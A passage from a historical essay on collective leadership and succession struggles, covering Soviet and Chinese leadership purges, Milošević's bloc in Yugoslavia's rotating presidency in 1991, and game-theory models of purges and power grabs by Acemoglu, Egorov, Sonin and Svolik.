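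Beria's defeat shows that the head of the police could lose a succession struggle, but it is consistent with the idea that force matters. His colleagues could call on the army, which was stronger than the police and whose officers had good reason to hate them. Malenkov admitted four years later that he and Khrushchev had been "without power or means" until Moskalenko helped them.

### Zhukov and the KGB in June 1957

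The armed services also affected the votes of June 1957, when the Central Committee overruled a Presidium majority that wanted to remove Khrushchev. On the first afternoon, Zhukov, by then defense minister, told the Presidium that the army would not support removing anyone from the leadership. By Serov's account, he and Zhukov also assured Khrushchev that they would not give up their posts unless the Central Committee told them to. Khrushchev replied that the Presidium had the right to dismiss them.

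Bulganin had complained that Serov sent KGB information only to Khrushchev. Khrushchev's opponents, who held a majority in the Presidium, wanted the KGB to answer to the whole body and apparently hoped to put Bulganin in charge of it. But they moved against Khrushchev without first gaining control of either the KGB or the army.

Military planes brought Central Committee members to Moscow. In Torigian's account, most of the group that walked in on the Presidium came from the army or the police, and Serov and Marshal Ivan Konev led it, although Ignatov often gets the credit. Maksim Saburov, one of Khrushchev's opponents, remarked, "today military officers, and tomorrow tanks".

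Zhukov offered to arrest Khrushchev's opponents, but Khrushchev was careful not to go that far, and Suslov asked what crimes the opponents could be accused of. When Molotov complained about tanks moving at night, Zhukov blamed Moskalenko, and Zhukov and Khrushchev both scolded Moskalenko for it.

Besides force, Zhukov contributed documents and his standing as the most famous Soviet general of the Second World War. He told the Central Committee that Molotov and Kaganovich had approved the execution of 38,679 people under Stalin, and that Malenkov had kept transcripts of marshals' private conversations in his safe. He later said he had raised these crimes in the Presidium partly to gain time and split the majority. Serov had reportedly supplied the documents and destroyed others that incriminated Khrushchev.

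It is therefore hard to tell how many Central Committee members responded to the threat of force, to the revelations or to Zhukov's reputation. Brown gives much of the credit to Furtseva, who had no troops. Torigian argues that Khrushchev could not have assembled the committee without the army. This is plausible for members in distant regions, but many already lived in Moscow. For them, seeing a marshal and the head of the KGB side with Khrushchev probably mattered more than the planes.

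### Why Zhukov fell four months later

Zhukov became a full member of the Presidium in June. In October his colleagues prepared the case against him while he was on an official trip to Yugoslavia and Albania. They dismissed him as defense minister on the day he returned. The Central Committee then expelled him from the leadership at its meeting of 28–29 October.

The main charge against Zhukov was that he had weakened the party's control over the army, including by setting up a school for saboteurs without telling the Central Committee. Ignatov also brought up his behavior during the June crisis, when Zhukov had proposed a compromise that would have abolished the post of first secretary and reprimanded Khrushchev. Khrushchev had therefore learned that Zhukov, who had saved him, might also bargain with his enemies.

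The army did not defend Zhukov. Other marshals, including Konev, spoke against him, and the troops obeyed the new minister, Rodion Malinovsky. Any theory in which force alone decides such struggles cannot easily explain how a committee voted the country's most celebrated soldier out of office. But Khrushchev and his allies waited until Zhukov was abroad to organize his removal, which suggests they were not sure a vote would be enough.

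### The KGB in October 1964

Vladimir Semichastny, who headed the KGB in 1964, joined the plot against Khrushchev. The KGB supplied Khrushchev's bodyguards and ran his secure telephones, so the people protecting him answered to one of the plotters. Semichastny later said that he changed the guards at Khrushchev's homes during the final Presidium meeting and had KGB officers inside the army report any troop movements around Moscow. A former bodyguard of Ignatov took his warning to Khrushchev's son because he believed the KGB's leaders were involved. Malinovsky agreed to the plan late, and the army stayed in its barracks.

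Torigian calls the KGB's role decisive, but the plotters did not feel safe even with its support. When Brezhnev heard that Khrushchev might have found out, he burst into tears and said that Khrushchev would shoot them all. When Petro Shelest, the Ukrainian party leader, suggested discussing the problem with Khrushchev at a meeting, Brezhnev told him that whoever spoke first would be the first to lose his place. At the final Presidium meeting, Aleksei Kosygin cut off a long speech by warning that Central Committee members might come and carry them all out, as in 1957.

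Few officials wanted to save Khrushchev because he had threatened their jobs. The KGB's involvement helps explain how the plotters could sound people out for months without his stopping them. Even with enough votes to remove him, they might have been arrested if the KGB had not supported them. If they had lacked the votes, the KGB chairman, Semichastny, would have been carrying out a police coup, and he might well have refused.

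### The arrest of the Gang of Four, October 1976

The Gang of Four had risen during the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign from 1966 against much of the party establishment. They were Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, and three Shanghai politicians, Zhang Chunqiao, Yao Wenyuan and Wang Hongwen. When Mao died on 9 September 1976, his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, was premier and the party's first vice chairman. The Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership group, had four members: Hua, Marshal Ye Jianying, Zhang and Wang.

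Both sides had the Soviet precedent in mind. In August, one of the Gang's allies in Shanghai asked for research into how Khrushchev had used the military to rise to power. In late September, when the Politburo member Wu De suggested using a meeting to deal with the Gang, his colleague Li Xiannian asked him whether he knew how Khrushchev had won.

Hua could probably have won a vote in the Politburo. Torigian counts at least six of the thirteen members in Beijing as supporters of the plan, while the Gang had four votes. But the Gang would probably have appealed to the Central Committee, where they had many supporters. Ye and Chen Yun, another party veteran, went through its membership several times and decided that force was safer.

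Wang Dongxing commanded the leaders' guards, and Hua asked him to plan the arrest of the Gang of Four. Ye, who had great prestige among the generals, supported the plan, as did Chen Xilian, who ran the army's daily affairs. The Gang had a strong formal position in the army because Zhang headed its political department, but the generals had little respect for him, and he complained that the post was a rubber stamp. Yao wrote in his diary, "I have no iron in my hand, just a pen". The Gang's allies had built up an armed militia in Shanghai, but it was a thousand kilometers from Beijing, where the arrests were to take place.

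On 6 October, Hua called Zhang and Wang to what they thought was a Standing Committee meeting, and the guards arrested them there. The guards detained Yao and Jiang the same evening. Soldiers took over the central radio and television stations and the party newspaper, *People's Daily*. The rest of the Politburo learned of the arrests that night and approved them. Jiang wrote to Hua asking whether the Central Committee had made the decision. It had not, and did not endorse the arrests until July 1977.

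Hua and his allies justified the arrests by saying that the Gang had been preparing a coup. Torigian and several other historians reject this, though Hua may have believed it. The Gang's allies in Shanghai thought the evidence was weak, and some wanted to fight. On 13 October Ma Tianshui, one of the city's leaders, told them that the militia could not resist the army, and they gave in.

| Episode | Who held which force | Who gave the order | The formal body before | The formal body after |
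|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beria, 1953 | Beria had the police and the guards; Bulganin and Zhukov had the army | Malenkov or Khrushchev | No clear Presidium vote | Central Committee endorsed the arrest without hearing Beria |
| Khrushchev's opponents, 1957 | Zhukov had the army; Serov had the KGB | Nobody ordered an arrest; Zhukov and Serov defied the majority | Presidium majority opposed Khrushchev | Central Committee overruled the majority |
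| Khrushchev, 1964 | Semichastny had the KGB and the guards; Malinovsky had the army | Brezhnev and his allies | Presidium almost unanimous against Khrushchev | Central Committee removed him without debate |
| Gang of Four, 1976 | Wang Dongxing had the guards; Ye and Chen Xilian had influence over the army; the Gang had a militia | Hua | No full Politburo vote | Politburo approved that night; Central Committee nine months later |

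### Force or votes?

The winners had the stronger armed services on their side each time, but they still cared about votes. Ye and Chen Yun kept counting Central Committee members, and they used force because they feared the committee would vote against them.

Military commanders also wanted orders from someone with a plausible right to give them. Moskalenko later justified arresting Beria by saying that the party had assigned him to do it. Ye told Hua in 1976 that it would have been difficult to act without Hua's approval, since Hua led both the party and the government. Hua's title therefore had some value, even though he used it to avoid a vote.

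The political scientist Victor Shih, who reviewed Torigian's book in 2023, agrees that commanders of armed bodies had unusual bargaining power but thinks it dismisses institutions too readily. Zhukov and Chen Xilian had hundreds of thousands of troops and never tried to become leader. Shih attributes this to a deeply rooted belief that the party should control the army. He also points out that the party's hierarchy survived Stalin and Mao, so only a few people at the top could compete for the leadership.

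This is a strong objection to the view that commanders decide who rules, but a weaker one to Torigian's narrower claim that they can choose which civilians to obey. Trotsky's defeat in the 1920s is a similar case. Torigian notes that by late 1923 Trotsky no longer ran the Red Army's daily affairs, while Stalin had the political police.

Shih also asks why the secret police mattered in Moscow but not in Beijing. Part of the answer may be that the Soviet police provided the leaders' bodyguards. In Beijing the guards answered to Wang Dongxing, who ran the party's central office, so a plotter could reach his rivals without the police ministry's help.

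Patronage seems to best explain who wanted a leader to stay or go, particularly in 1964. Control of the police and army better explains whether a vote took place, which body held it and who was free to attend. The losers in 1953 and 1976 never got to put their case to the Central Committee, while those in 1957 spoke to a larger body than the one they had chosen.

### Why rulers divide armed bodies

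Beria had combined the ordinary police, the secret police and the leaders' guards in one ministry, so his colleagues could turn only to the army. After his arrest they made an army general a deputy head of the interior ministry. In 1954 they moved the secret police into a separate body, the KGB, and made it a committee rather than a ministry, which Kaganovich said would bring it under closer party control. They also stopped the police from eavesdropping on three marshals, including Zhukov.

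A leader who keeps the army, the police and the guards under separate commanders can use one force against another, and a plotter has to win over more than one commander or hope that the rest stay neutral. This protection fails if the commanders cooperate. In 1957 Zhukov and Serov together defied the Presidium, and in 1964 the heads of the KGB and the army both accepted Khrushchev's removal. Dividing the forces also gives plotters more people to approach. Beria's colleagues could recruit Moskalenko only because Beria did not control the army.

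Leaders replace commanders, including those who helped them. Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov in 1957 and moved Serov out of the KGB in 1958. Brezhnev replaced Semichastny with Andropov as head of the KGB in 1967 and gave Andropov two deputies who were old associates of Brezhnev. In China, Wang Dongxing and Chen Xilian lost their Politburo seats in 1980, and Xi Jinping has since purged many senior commanders.

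These dismissals worked because officers accepted the new commander, and the arrests worked because soldiers and guards were willing to carry them out. Several of the men involved had doubts. Moskalenko, for example, refused to question Beria with only two police officials present and insisted that two other senior officers take part. AI-run forces could remove the check that this need for human cooperation places on leaders.

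## Yugoslavia's rotating presidency and Milošević's four votes, 1974–1991

As in Switzerland and Uruguay, outsiders chose the members of Yugoslavia's collective presidency, so no member could fill it with allies. By the end of 1988 it had eight members, one chosen by each of the country's six republics and two provinces. Slobodan Milošević, the leader of Serbia, never held a seat, but he gained control of four by changing who governed the republics and provinces that filled them.

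### A presidency to follow Tito

Josip Broz Tito led Yugoslavia from the Second World War until he died in May 1980. In a 1970 speech, he said that a contest for his job could cause a grave crisis, and that a collective presidency would prevent one. *Od mira do rata* ("From Peace to War") (Nikolić and Petrović, 2011), an edition of the presidency's documents, reprints part of the speech. It also quotes a contemporary, Milan Trešnjić, who suspected that Tito mainly wanted to stop Edvard Kardelj, the chief author of the constitutional reforms, from succeeding him.

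The presidency began in 1971 with 23 members, including Tito, and soon proved unwieldy. The 1974 constitution reduced it to nine, with one member from each republic and province plus the head of the ruling party, the League of Communists. An amendment abolished the party's seat in November 1988.

Members served for five years, and the chair passed to a different republic or province every year. The chair could call and run meetings but had no other special powers. The constitution let Tito be president without a term limit, so the rotation started only when he died.

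The members were jointly commander-in-chief of the armed forces. They could order the army into action in peacetime and delegate parts of the command to the defense minister. They decided most questions by a simple majority of the members present, which meant five votes if all eight attended. A few matters, such as proposing a constitutional amendment, required a two-thirds majority, or six votes.

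Nikolić and Petrović think the rotation stopped members from accumulating personal power but also weakened the state, and they note that most citizens did not know who was chairing the presidency. As power shifted to the republics during the 1980s, the members increasingly behaved like ambassadors. A politician who controlled several republics or provinces could therefore control several votes, and the one-year limit would not apply to him.

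### How Milošević gained the seats

Milošević became head of Serbia's communist party in 1986. The two provinces, Vojvodina and Kosovo, were legally part of Serbia, but each had its own seat in the presidency and could block changes to Serbia's constitution. Many Serbs resented this, especially because most people in Kosovo were Albanian. Milošević took up the cause of Kosovo's Serb minority, and his supporters organized mass rallies against officials who opposed him.

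In October 1988 a crowd besieged the government buildings in Novi Sad, Vojvodina's capital, and the province's leaders resigned. Montenegro's leaders came under the same pressure. *Montenegro Leaders Quit*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the premier and his cabinet of 25 resigned after five ministers failed to win a secret confidence vote in parliament. By mid-January 1989 crowds had also forced out the republic's party and state leaders. Allies of Milošević took over in both places.

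Kosovo's Albanian leaders had less chance of staying in office, because Milošević could use the federation against them. When their dismissal led to strikes and demonstrations, the federal presidency imposed emergency measures in February 1989. The next month, with tanks outside, Kosovo's assembly accepted amendments that gave Serbia control of the province's police and courts. Serbia dissolved the assembly in July 1990. The presidency members from the other republics had thus helped Milošević take Kosovo's seat, which he later used against them.

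The members' five-year terms ended in May 1989, soon after these changes, so the new leaderships could fill the seats of Vojvodina, Montenegro and Kosovo. Serbia sent Borisav Jović, a close ally of Milošević. Jović later testified to the ICTY (2003), the UN tribunal that tried Milošević for war crimes. He said he could disagree with Milošević in private but could not change his mind, and that Milošević always got his way.

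Slovenia and Bosnia chose their members by popular vote. In Slovenia, the economist Janez Drnovšek beat an established party official. Bosnia's assembly called its vote after failing to agree on anyone, and voters picked Bogić Bogićević from five candidates. Croatia replaced its member with Stjepan Mesić in August 1990, after the nationalists won its first multiparty election. Vasil Tupurkovski represented Macedonia.

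All these members paid attention to their home governments. In his memoir, *Escape from Hell*, Drnovšek describes consulting Slovenia's leaders before and after the important sessions, and he assumes that Croatia's president gave Mesić orders. Unlike the other republics' leaders, Milošević had more than one member to instruct.

### Why four votes could block but not command

When all eight members voted, Milošević's four votes were enough to block any decision, but he needed a fifth to pass one. Until November 1988, the head of the League of Communists also had a seat and would have had the deciding vote in a four-four split. The amendment that removed that seat made a permanent tie possible while Milošević was acquiring the votes to produce one.

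Milošević could not count on all four votes either. Riza Sapunxhiu, the Kosovo member, was an Albanian who usually voted with Serbia. But in the spring of 1990 he joined Drnovšek's majority for an amnesty for political prisoners, many of them Albanians. Mesić later recalled asking him how he could support Serbia against the interests of Kosovo's people. Sapunxhiu answered that he could still do a little good in the presidency, and that he would not last until the next session if he voted against Serbia.

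### The votes of March 1991

By early 1991 Slovenia and Croatia were preparing to leave the federation and building up their own armed forces. On 9 March a large opposition rally in Belgrade also threatened Milošević at home. Peščanik's *The break up of Yugoslavia part II* quotes Jović's diary, in which he orders the defense minister, General Veljko Kadijević, to put the army on the streets. Milošević would send a formal request, and the presidency would approve it the next day.

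Officials collected the members' votes by telephone that evening. According to Serbian Digest's *The Chronology of Disintegration*, only Mesić and Drnovšek opposed the use of tanks. Bogićević and Tupurkovski agreed to it and then had great trouble explaining their decision at home. Three days later both refused the army's much larger request, but their agreement to the tanks shows that they did not oppose every use of the army on principle.

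Jović called the presidency to a military command post in Belgrade on 12 March, at a few hours' notice. Drnovšek feared a coup and stayed in Ljubljana, but sent word that he was voting no. Mesić arrived so nervous that he asked whether he was under arrest. The room had no heating, and a camera was filming.

Kadijević asked for a state of emergency throughout Yugoslavia, the suspension of all laws that conflicted with the federal constitution, and a partial mobilization. The army would disarm the republics' illegal units. Any republic that wanted to leave would hold a referendum, and the country would have a new constitution within six months.

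Jović doubted he could get a majority for a state of emergency. During a break he persuaded the generals to drop those words and ask only for "readiness" measures, including the partial mobilization. He then asked each member in turn for his position.

Jugoslav Kostić of Vojvodina accepted the proposal. Mesić and Tupurkovski rejected it. Bogićević said he could not accept the text as it stood, he was still unsure whether readiness counted as an emergency measure, and the army was prepared for any task anyway. When Sapunxhiu hesitated, Jović asked whether he had heard enough. Sapunxhiu said he had. Jović then asked, "So you accept?", but the published record contains no answer.

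Tupurkovski remembered four votes in favor, including Sapunxhiu's, and two against. He also remembered Bogićević sitting in silence while Jović shouted at him to vote one way or the other. Four would have been a majority of the seven members in the room. But Drnovšek says the presidency normally counted votes sent in by absent members, and Jović evidently believed he needed a fifth. Jović announced that the presidency had been unable to reach a decision.

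Bogićević later told interviewers that he had refused because he was thinking only of the young conscripts whom a yes vote would have sent to war against their own country. He may well have been, but in the session he sounded more like a man looking for a procedural way out. His position was harder than Mesić's or Drnovšek's, since he was a Serb and many Serbs would regard him as a traitor. He told Drnovšek that callers had threatened to kill his family. He was probably difficult to dismiss quickly, because Bosnia's voters had chosen him and three rival national parties now shared power there.

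### Three more days

That night, with Jović's agreement, Kadijević flew secretly to Moscow to ask the Soviet defense minister for protection if the West intervened, but he came back without a promise. Jović wrote in his diary that on 13 March Kadijević told him and Milošević that the army would carry out a coup whatever the presidency decided. According to the diary, a favorable vote would still be useful as cover for the first 48 hours of mobilization, because otherwise the presidency might meet and dismiss the generals. In his memoirs, Kadijević denies part of this and says he only reported on his trip.

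Jović also wrote that he decided to resign if the next vote failed, to ask the members from Montenegro and Vojvodina to do the same, and to leave the army "room to act". On 14 March, with Drnovšek now present, the generals brought back a slightly different proposal. A majority was clearly going to refuse it, and Jović tried to close the meeting by announcing that he, Kostić and Nenad Bućin of Montenegro would no longer take part in commanding the army. He said the supreme command could no longer function, since some decisions required six votes and only five members would be left.

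Drnovšek objected that Jović could resign but could not dissolve the presidency by himself. The members met again the next day and rejected the proposal by five votes to three, with Sapunxhiu in the majority. Kadijević replied that the general staff had a right and a duty to draw its own conclusions. Jović resigned that evening. The *Roanoke Times* article *Yugoslavian Leader Resigns* (1991) quotes him as refusing to go along with decisions that were "leading to the break up of the country". Bućin and Kostić resigned too.

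| Member | 9 March: army in Belgrade | 12 March: readiness and mobilization | 15 March: revised proposal | 15 May: Mesić as chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vojvodina | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Montenegro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Abstained (new member) |
| Kosovo | Yes | Accounts differ | No | No (new member) |
| Bosnia | Yes | Did not accept | No | Yes |
| Macedonia | Yes | No | No | Yes |
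| Croatia | No | No | No | Yes |
| Slovenia | No | No, from Ljubljana | No | Yes |
| Result | Approved | Failed | Failed | Failed |

On 16 March Milošević declared on television that Serbia would no longer obey the presidency. The five remaining members met under Mesić, the vice-chair. Drnovšek had hesitated to return to Belgrade, but the presidency could not have met without him. If Sapunxhiu had also resigned, Milošević's four seats would have denied it a quorum. Kadijević did not attend, and according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the presidency had heard nothing from the high command three days after its warning.

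The army stayed in its barracks. Drnovšek guesses that Kadijević could not decide what to do and that American pressure and the lack of Soviet support discouraged him. The refusal of 15 March probably mattered as well, since the generals had spent four days seeking a legal order and would have had to act without one, using conscripts from every republic. Their hesitation protected the presidency only temporarily.

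On 18 March Serbia's parliament rejected Jović's resignation, and he returned to the chair. The parliament also dismissed Sapunxhiu. Under the constitution only Kosovo's assembly could choose the province's member, but Serbia had dissolved that assembly, so the Serbian parliament chose Sejdo Bajramović, a retired warrant officer whom Drnovšek calls a puppet. Montenegro replaced Bućin with Branko Kostić. Milošević's bloc again held four seats, now without its least dependable member.

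### How far to trust the participants

Nikolić and Petrović could not find a full transcript of the March sessions. They reconstructed the meeting of 12 March from memoirs, interviews and footage that Belgrade Television broadcast in October 1991 in a film about who had betrayed Yugoslavia. Drnovšek noticed that the film's editors had cut his arguments more than anyone else's.

The memoirs have their own slant. Drnovšek, who became prime minister of independent Slovenia in 1992, portrays himself as the patient advocate of compromise. Jović published his diary in 1995, when he had reason to blame someone else for the failure. According to a review in the Serbian Digest, the diary mentions Kadijević as many as 180 times, more often than it mentions Milošević, and Jović criticizes the general for his indecision. The diary is still valuable where it reflects badly on Jović, as when he records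 that he meant his resignation to make way for the army.

### No chair, then half a presidency

Croatia was next in the rotation, so Mesić was due to succeed Jović as chair on 15 May 1991. The vote to confirm a new chair had always been a formality. According to Jović's diary, he, Milošević, Montenegro's president and Jugoslav Kostić had agreed two days earlier that Mesić could not be elected. Serbia, Vojvodina and Kosovo voted against Mesić, the Los Angeles Times reported, and Montenegro abstained. He received four of the five votes he needed. A second attempt that week also failed.

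Yugoslavia's presidency therefore had no lawful chair when Slovenia and Croatia declared independence on 25 June and the army went into action in Slovenia. Milošević's allies had complained in March that the country lacked a functioning supreme command, but their refusal to accept Mesić left it without one for six weeks. They gave way on the night of 30 June, after foreign ministers from the European Community came to Belgrade and pressed them.

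Becoming chair gave Mesić little power over the army. In September, with fighting spreading in Croatia, he ordered the troops back to barracks. Kadijević refused, saying the chair could not give orders without a decision of the presidency. Kadijević was right about the rule. The founders had written it to stop one person from taking Tito's place, but it now allowed a general to disobey his nominal commander. On 21 September, Mesić announced that the army had carried out a virtual coup (Annear 1991, *Army 'coup' against Yugoslav presidency*).

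On 1 October a session of the presidency declared an imminent threat of war; the decision was later read out at the ICTY. Two days later the members from Serbia, Montenegro, Vojvodina and Kosovo announced that this threat allowed them to act for the whole presidency by a majority of those present. They also claimed some of the federal parliament's powers. They had one member fewer than the five who had kept the presidency operating in March, and were two short of the six votes needed to change its rules of procedure. Branko Kostić, a witness for Milošević's defense at the ICTY, called the group the presidency "in its reduced composition".

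Milošević's bloc finally got a majority by redefining the presidency so that only the bloc's four votes counted. The other four republics and the European Community did not accept the change.

### Break-up instead of one-person rule

The European Community had set up an arbitration commission under the French judge Robert Badinter to advise on the legal questions. Pellet's *The Opinions of the Badinter Arbitration Committee* reprints its first opinion, of 29 November 1991. The commission reasoned that a federal state exists only if its common institutions represent its members and hold effective power. It found that the presidency, the army and the other main federal institutions no longer met the test of participation and representation, and concluded that Yugoslavia was "in the process of dissolution". By July 1992 it considered the dissolution complete and held that no state could claim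 to be the sole successor.

This was a serious loss for Milošević. Serbia had argued that the other republics were seceding from a Yugoslavia that continued to exist, in which case whoever held the federal institutions would have kept its legal identity. Woźnica (2025) argues that the commission's work was inseparable from the political needs of the European governments that created it. That is a fair warning about the legal conclusion, but it does not change the fact that half of the presidency's members were making decisions that most of the country would not obey.

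The four did not fully control even the army that fought for them. A general later said they had approved a plan to advance on Zagreb, the Croatian capital, but Jović told the ICTY that they had never discussed it. Jović had good reason to deny discussing it, since admitting it would have meant accepting responsibility for the campaign. His other example is more convincing because it embarrassed Milošević. In the spring of 1992 Branko Kostić, without consulting Milošević, drew up a list of generals to retire that included Serbia's own defense minister. Milošević was furious, but the minister had to carry on as a civilian.

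Some scholars blame the constitution more than Milošević. Šturanović (2024), in *Federalizam po Ustavu SFRJ iz 1974. godine*, argues that requiring consensus gave every republic and province a veto, which blocked federal decisions. These vetoes explain much of the paralysis over economic and constitutional reform in the 1980s. They explain the presidency's deadlock less well, because no member had a veto there and an ordinary majority defeated the army's proposal on 15 March. The tie that followed arose because Serbia replaced the Kosovo member. Slovenia and Croatia might well have left anyway, since their voters wanted independence, but a working presidency could have negotiated the terms and kept control of the army.

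Milošević never ruled all of Yugoslavia, and by 1991 he may no longer have wanted to. According to extracts from Jović's diary that the prosecution read to the tribunal, Milošević was ready that January to let Croatia leave if the army held the areas where Serbs lived. The federation broke up, and the wars in Croatia and Bosnia killed more than 100,000 people. In April 1992 Serbia and Montenegro, which had supplied all four of his votes, formed a smaller Yugoslavia. Milošević dominated it until he lost an election in 2000.

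## Game theory on why power-sharing fails, 2008–2012

When Milošević announced in March 1991 that Serbia would no longer obey Yugoslavia's presidency, no court or police force could make him comply. Octavian's fellow triumvirs and Stalin's colleagues also had nobody outside their group to enforce their agreement to share power. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can help work out when such an agreement will hold anyway.

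Two models from this period are especially useful for understanding collective leadership. In Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's 2008 model, members of a group can purge one another. In Milan Svolik's 2009 model, a leader gradually takes power from his colleagues.

### Why three can be safer than two

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, an early version of the 2008 article, ask which groups survive when a strong enough faction can always get rid of the rest. The model rests on these assumptions:

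- Each member has a fixed amount of power, and everyone knows how much.
- Any faction with more than half of the group's total power can purge the others, at no cost.
- Purged members lose everything and never return, and their power disappears with them.
- The survivors divide the benefits of ruling in proportion to their power. Each member therefore wants to survive first of all, and then to share with as few others as possible.
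- Nobody can make a binding promise not to purge again.
- Everyone thinks ahead to the final outcome before supporting a purge.

Now suppose the members are nearly equal in strength. A larger faction is always stronger than a smaller one, but no two factions are exactly equal.

A single ruler has no colleague who could purge him. In a group of two, the slightly stronger member has more than half the power, so he purges the other. In a group of three, nobody can act alone. Any two could purge the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because he knows his partner would purge him next, so the group is stable.

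In a group of four, any three members can purge the fourth and then be safe from one another, so they do. Three members are also a majority in a group of five. In a group of six, the three strongest have slightly more than half the power, which is enough to purge the other three.

A group of seven is stable because no three members have a majority. A purge would need at least four supporters, but a group of four, five or six would then shrink to three. Members who expect to be removed later will oppose the first purge, and the three who would benefit can't carry it out alone. By the same reasoning, each stable size is twice the previous one plus one, so the next is fifteen.

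Raising the threshold makes some groups safer and others less safe. If a purge requires more than two-thirds of the power, the stable group sizes up to seven become one, two, four and seven. A group of two is now stable because neither member has two-thirds of the power. That makes a group of three unstable, because the two strongest members together have slightly more than two-thirds and can purge the third without fear of each other.

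In 1797, three of the French Directory's five members purged the other two, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that a group of seven can be stable, but this does not explain why Switzerland's seven-member Federal Council has lasted, because its members cannot expel one another.

### Unequal members: Lepidus and Beria

When members' power differs widely, the strongest may be purged first. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, explain this with four people whose power is 3, 4, 5 and 10. The three weaker members have 12 between them, enough to purge the strongest. Any two of them could then outweigh the third, but neither would be safe in the remaining pair, so the three can trust one another. None of them would join the strongest member in a group of three, because he has more power than any two of them combined.

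Acemoglu and his co-authors suggested that this resembles Beria's fall after Stalin died. If a fifth person with a power of 20 joins the group, it becomes stable again. Together, the other four have 22 and could remove him, but the member with 10 refuses to help because he would be removed next. This neatly explains why Beria might have been safer while Stalin lived, although it is easy to choose numbers that fit a case once the result is known.

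The model explains what happened next less well. Beria's main colleagues should have seen that removing one another was dangerous, but Molotov and Malenkov turned on each other in 1955, perhaps because they failed to think ahead. Khrushchev was also gaining power by appointing regional officials, whereas the model assumes that power is fixed. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, list hiring loyalists for jobs that require competence as one of the common patterns that newer research tries to explain.

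In Rome, the model correctly predicts that Antony and Octavian would not share power for long after Lepidus fell. It explains Lepidus's fall less well. Under the model, the weaker of the other two triumvirs should have protected him, but Antony was away fighting the Parthians and Octavian did not need his consent. Lepidus's soldiers also changed sides, so his power passed to Octavian instead of disappearing. Gaining that power gave Octavian a much better reason to remove him than a larger share of the benefits would have.

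### Small grabs and the threat of revolt

Svolik's model allows a leader's power to grow. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the 2012 book that develops the argument of his 2009 article, begins with a leader who cannot govern alone and relies on allies such as generals or senior party members. The leader wants more power than they agreed to give him, and they can stop him only by threatening to replace him. Svolik calls an attempt to replace him a rebellion, though in practice it may be a coup or a plot among a few colleagues.

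The leader decides whether to take a little extra power, for example by giving an army command to a friend. His allies cannot see exactly what he has done. If they suspect him, they must decide whether to revolt, risking their jobs or their lives if they fail. If they do nothing, or revolt and fail, he keeps the power he took. This makes him stronger in the next round, so a revolt is less likely to succeed and his allies have less reason to attempt one.

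Svolik calls an autocracy "contested" while the allies can still restrain the leader, if imperfectly, by threatening to revolt. It becomes "established" when he is so powerful that the threat is no longer credible. This distinction depends on how much power the allies still have over the leader, while Gill's distinction between predominant and dominant leaders depends on how the leader treats his colleagues.

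A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a leader crosses from one to the other. Five colleagues each have a fifth of the power, and one of them is the leader. He can take five percentage points at a time. If the others notice, they can revolt, and their chance of success is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share he had before his latest grab. Compared with doing nothing, success is worth 2 to them and failure costs them 3. They will revolt only if

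2(1 − *s*) > 3*s*, which means *s* < 0.4.

Once the leader has 40 percent of the power, his colleagues no longer revolt, even though they would still have a 60 percent chance of winning. In general, if they gain *G* from success and lose *L* from failure, they stop revolting when the leader's share of power, *s*, reaches *G*/(*G* + *L*). A leader who punishes failed plotters more harshly therefore needs less power to become established.

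Suppose that the leader cares only about the share of power he ends up with, and that he gets nothing if his colleagues remove him. If he reaches 40 percent, he can take everything. Starting at 20 percent, he needs four successful grabs. If his colleagues notice half of them, he survives the first with a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and his chance of surviving all four is

0.6 × 0.625 × 0.65 × 0.675 ≈ 0.16.

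A leader who holds 20 percent of power keeps to the agreement, because a 16 percent chance of total power is worth less than the share he already has. But if he starts at 25 percent, his chance of reaching 40 percent is about 27 percent, and it makes sense to try.

| Leader's share of power | Chance that a revolt succeeds | Colleagues' expected gain from a revolt | Share of grabs they must notice to deter him |
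|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.00 | About 46% |
| 25% | 75% | 0.75 | About 53% |
| 30% | 70% | 0.50 | About 67% |
| 35% | 65% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 40% | 60% | 0 | They cannot deter him |

A group that can restrain a leader who is their equal may therefore fail to do so after a small change in his favor, such as the death of a rival. At 35 percent, the leader is indifferent between keeping and breaking the agreement, even if his colleagues notice everything.

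In the example, most leaders who try this fail. Svolik likewise expects personal autocracy to be rare, though he thinks it will keep emerging in all kinds of dictatorships.

### Caesar, Khrushchev and the limits of secrecy

Caesar's career fits the later stages of Svolik's model, because by the time the senate tried to end his command he was strong enough to win a civil war. But he had gained his army openly, so secrecy can't explain why his opponents acted so late. Secrecy may not be essential, however. In his book Svolik emphasizes uncertainty about whether a revolt will succeed, which can discourage even colleagues who know exactly what the leader is doing.

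The model fits Khrushchev's case less well. It implies that he would be harder to remove after surviving the revolt of 1957, but his colleagues ousted him in 1964, when the officials he had appointed feared for their jobs.

*And Then There Was One!* (2012), Svolik's chapter on the path to personal dictatorship, opens with a remark by the historian Oleg Khlevniuk that supreme authority in the Soviet Union took only two forms, oligarchy and dictatorship, and that dictatorship existed only under Stalin. On that view, Khrushchev never left the contested stage. This is plausible, but it relies on knowing that he later fell. In 1958 his colleagues could not reliably tell whether he was established without attempting another revolt.

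### How dictators lost office

Svolik collected data on 316 leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He excluded those who died naturally or left office through an election, a hereditary succession or a vote by a ruling body. He could identify how 303 of the leaders fell. Regime insiders removed 205 of those 303, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings brought down 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Removal by insiders was still the most common way to fall among leaders who had lasted at least a year.

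These figures are strong evidence that a dictator should worry about his colleagues at least as much as about crowds. The insiders' two-thirds share covers only leadership changes that broke official rules or established conventions. Gehlbach and colleagues report from Svolik's data that such changes were about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships, so insiders probably account for a little under half of the total. Some classifications also depend on judgment. For example, Svolik counts Khrushchev's removal as a coup, although the Central Committee voted for it.

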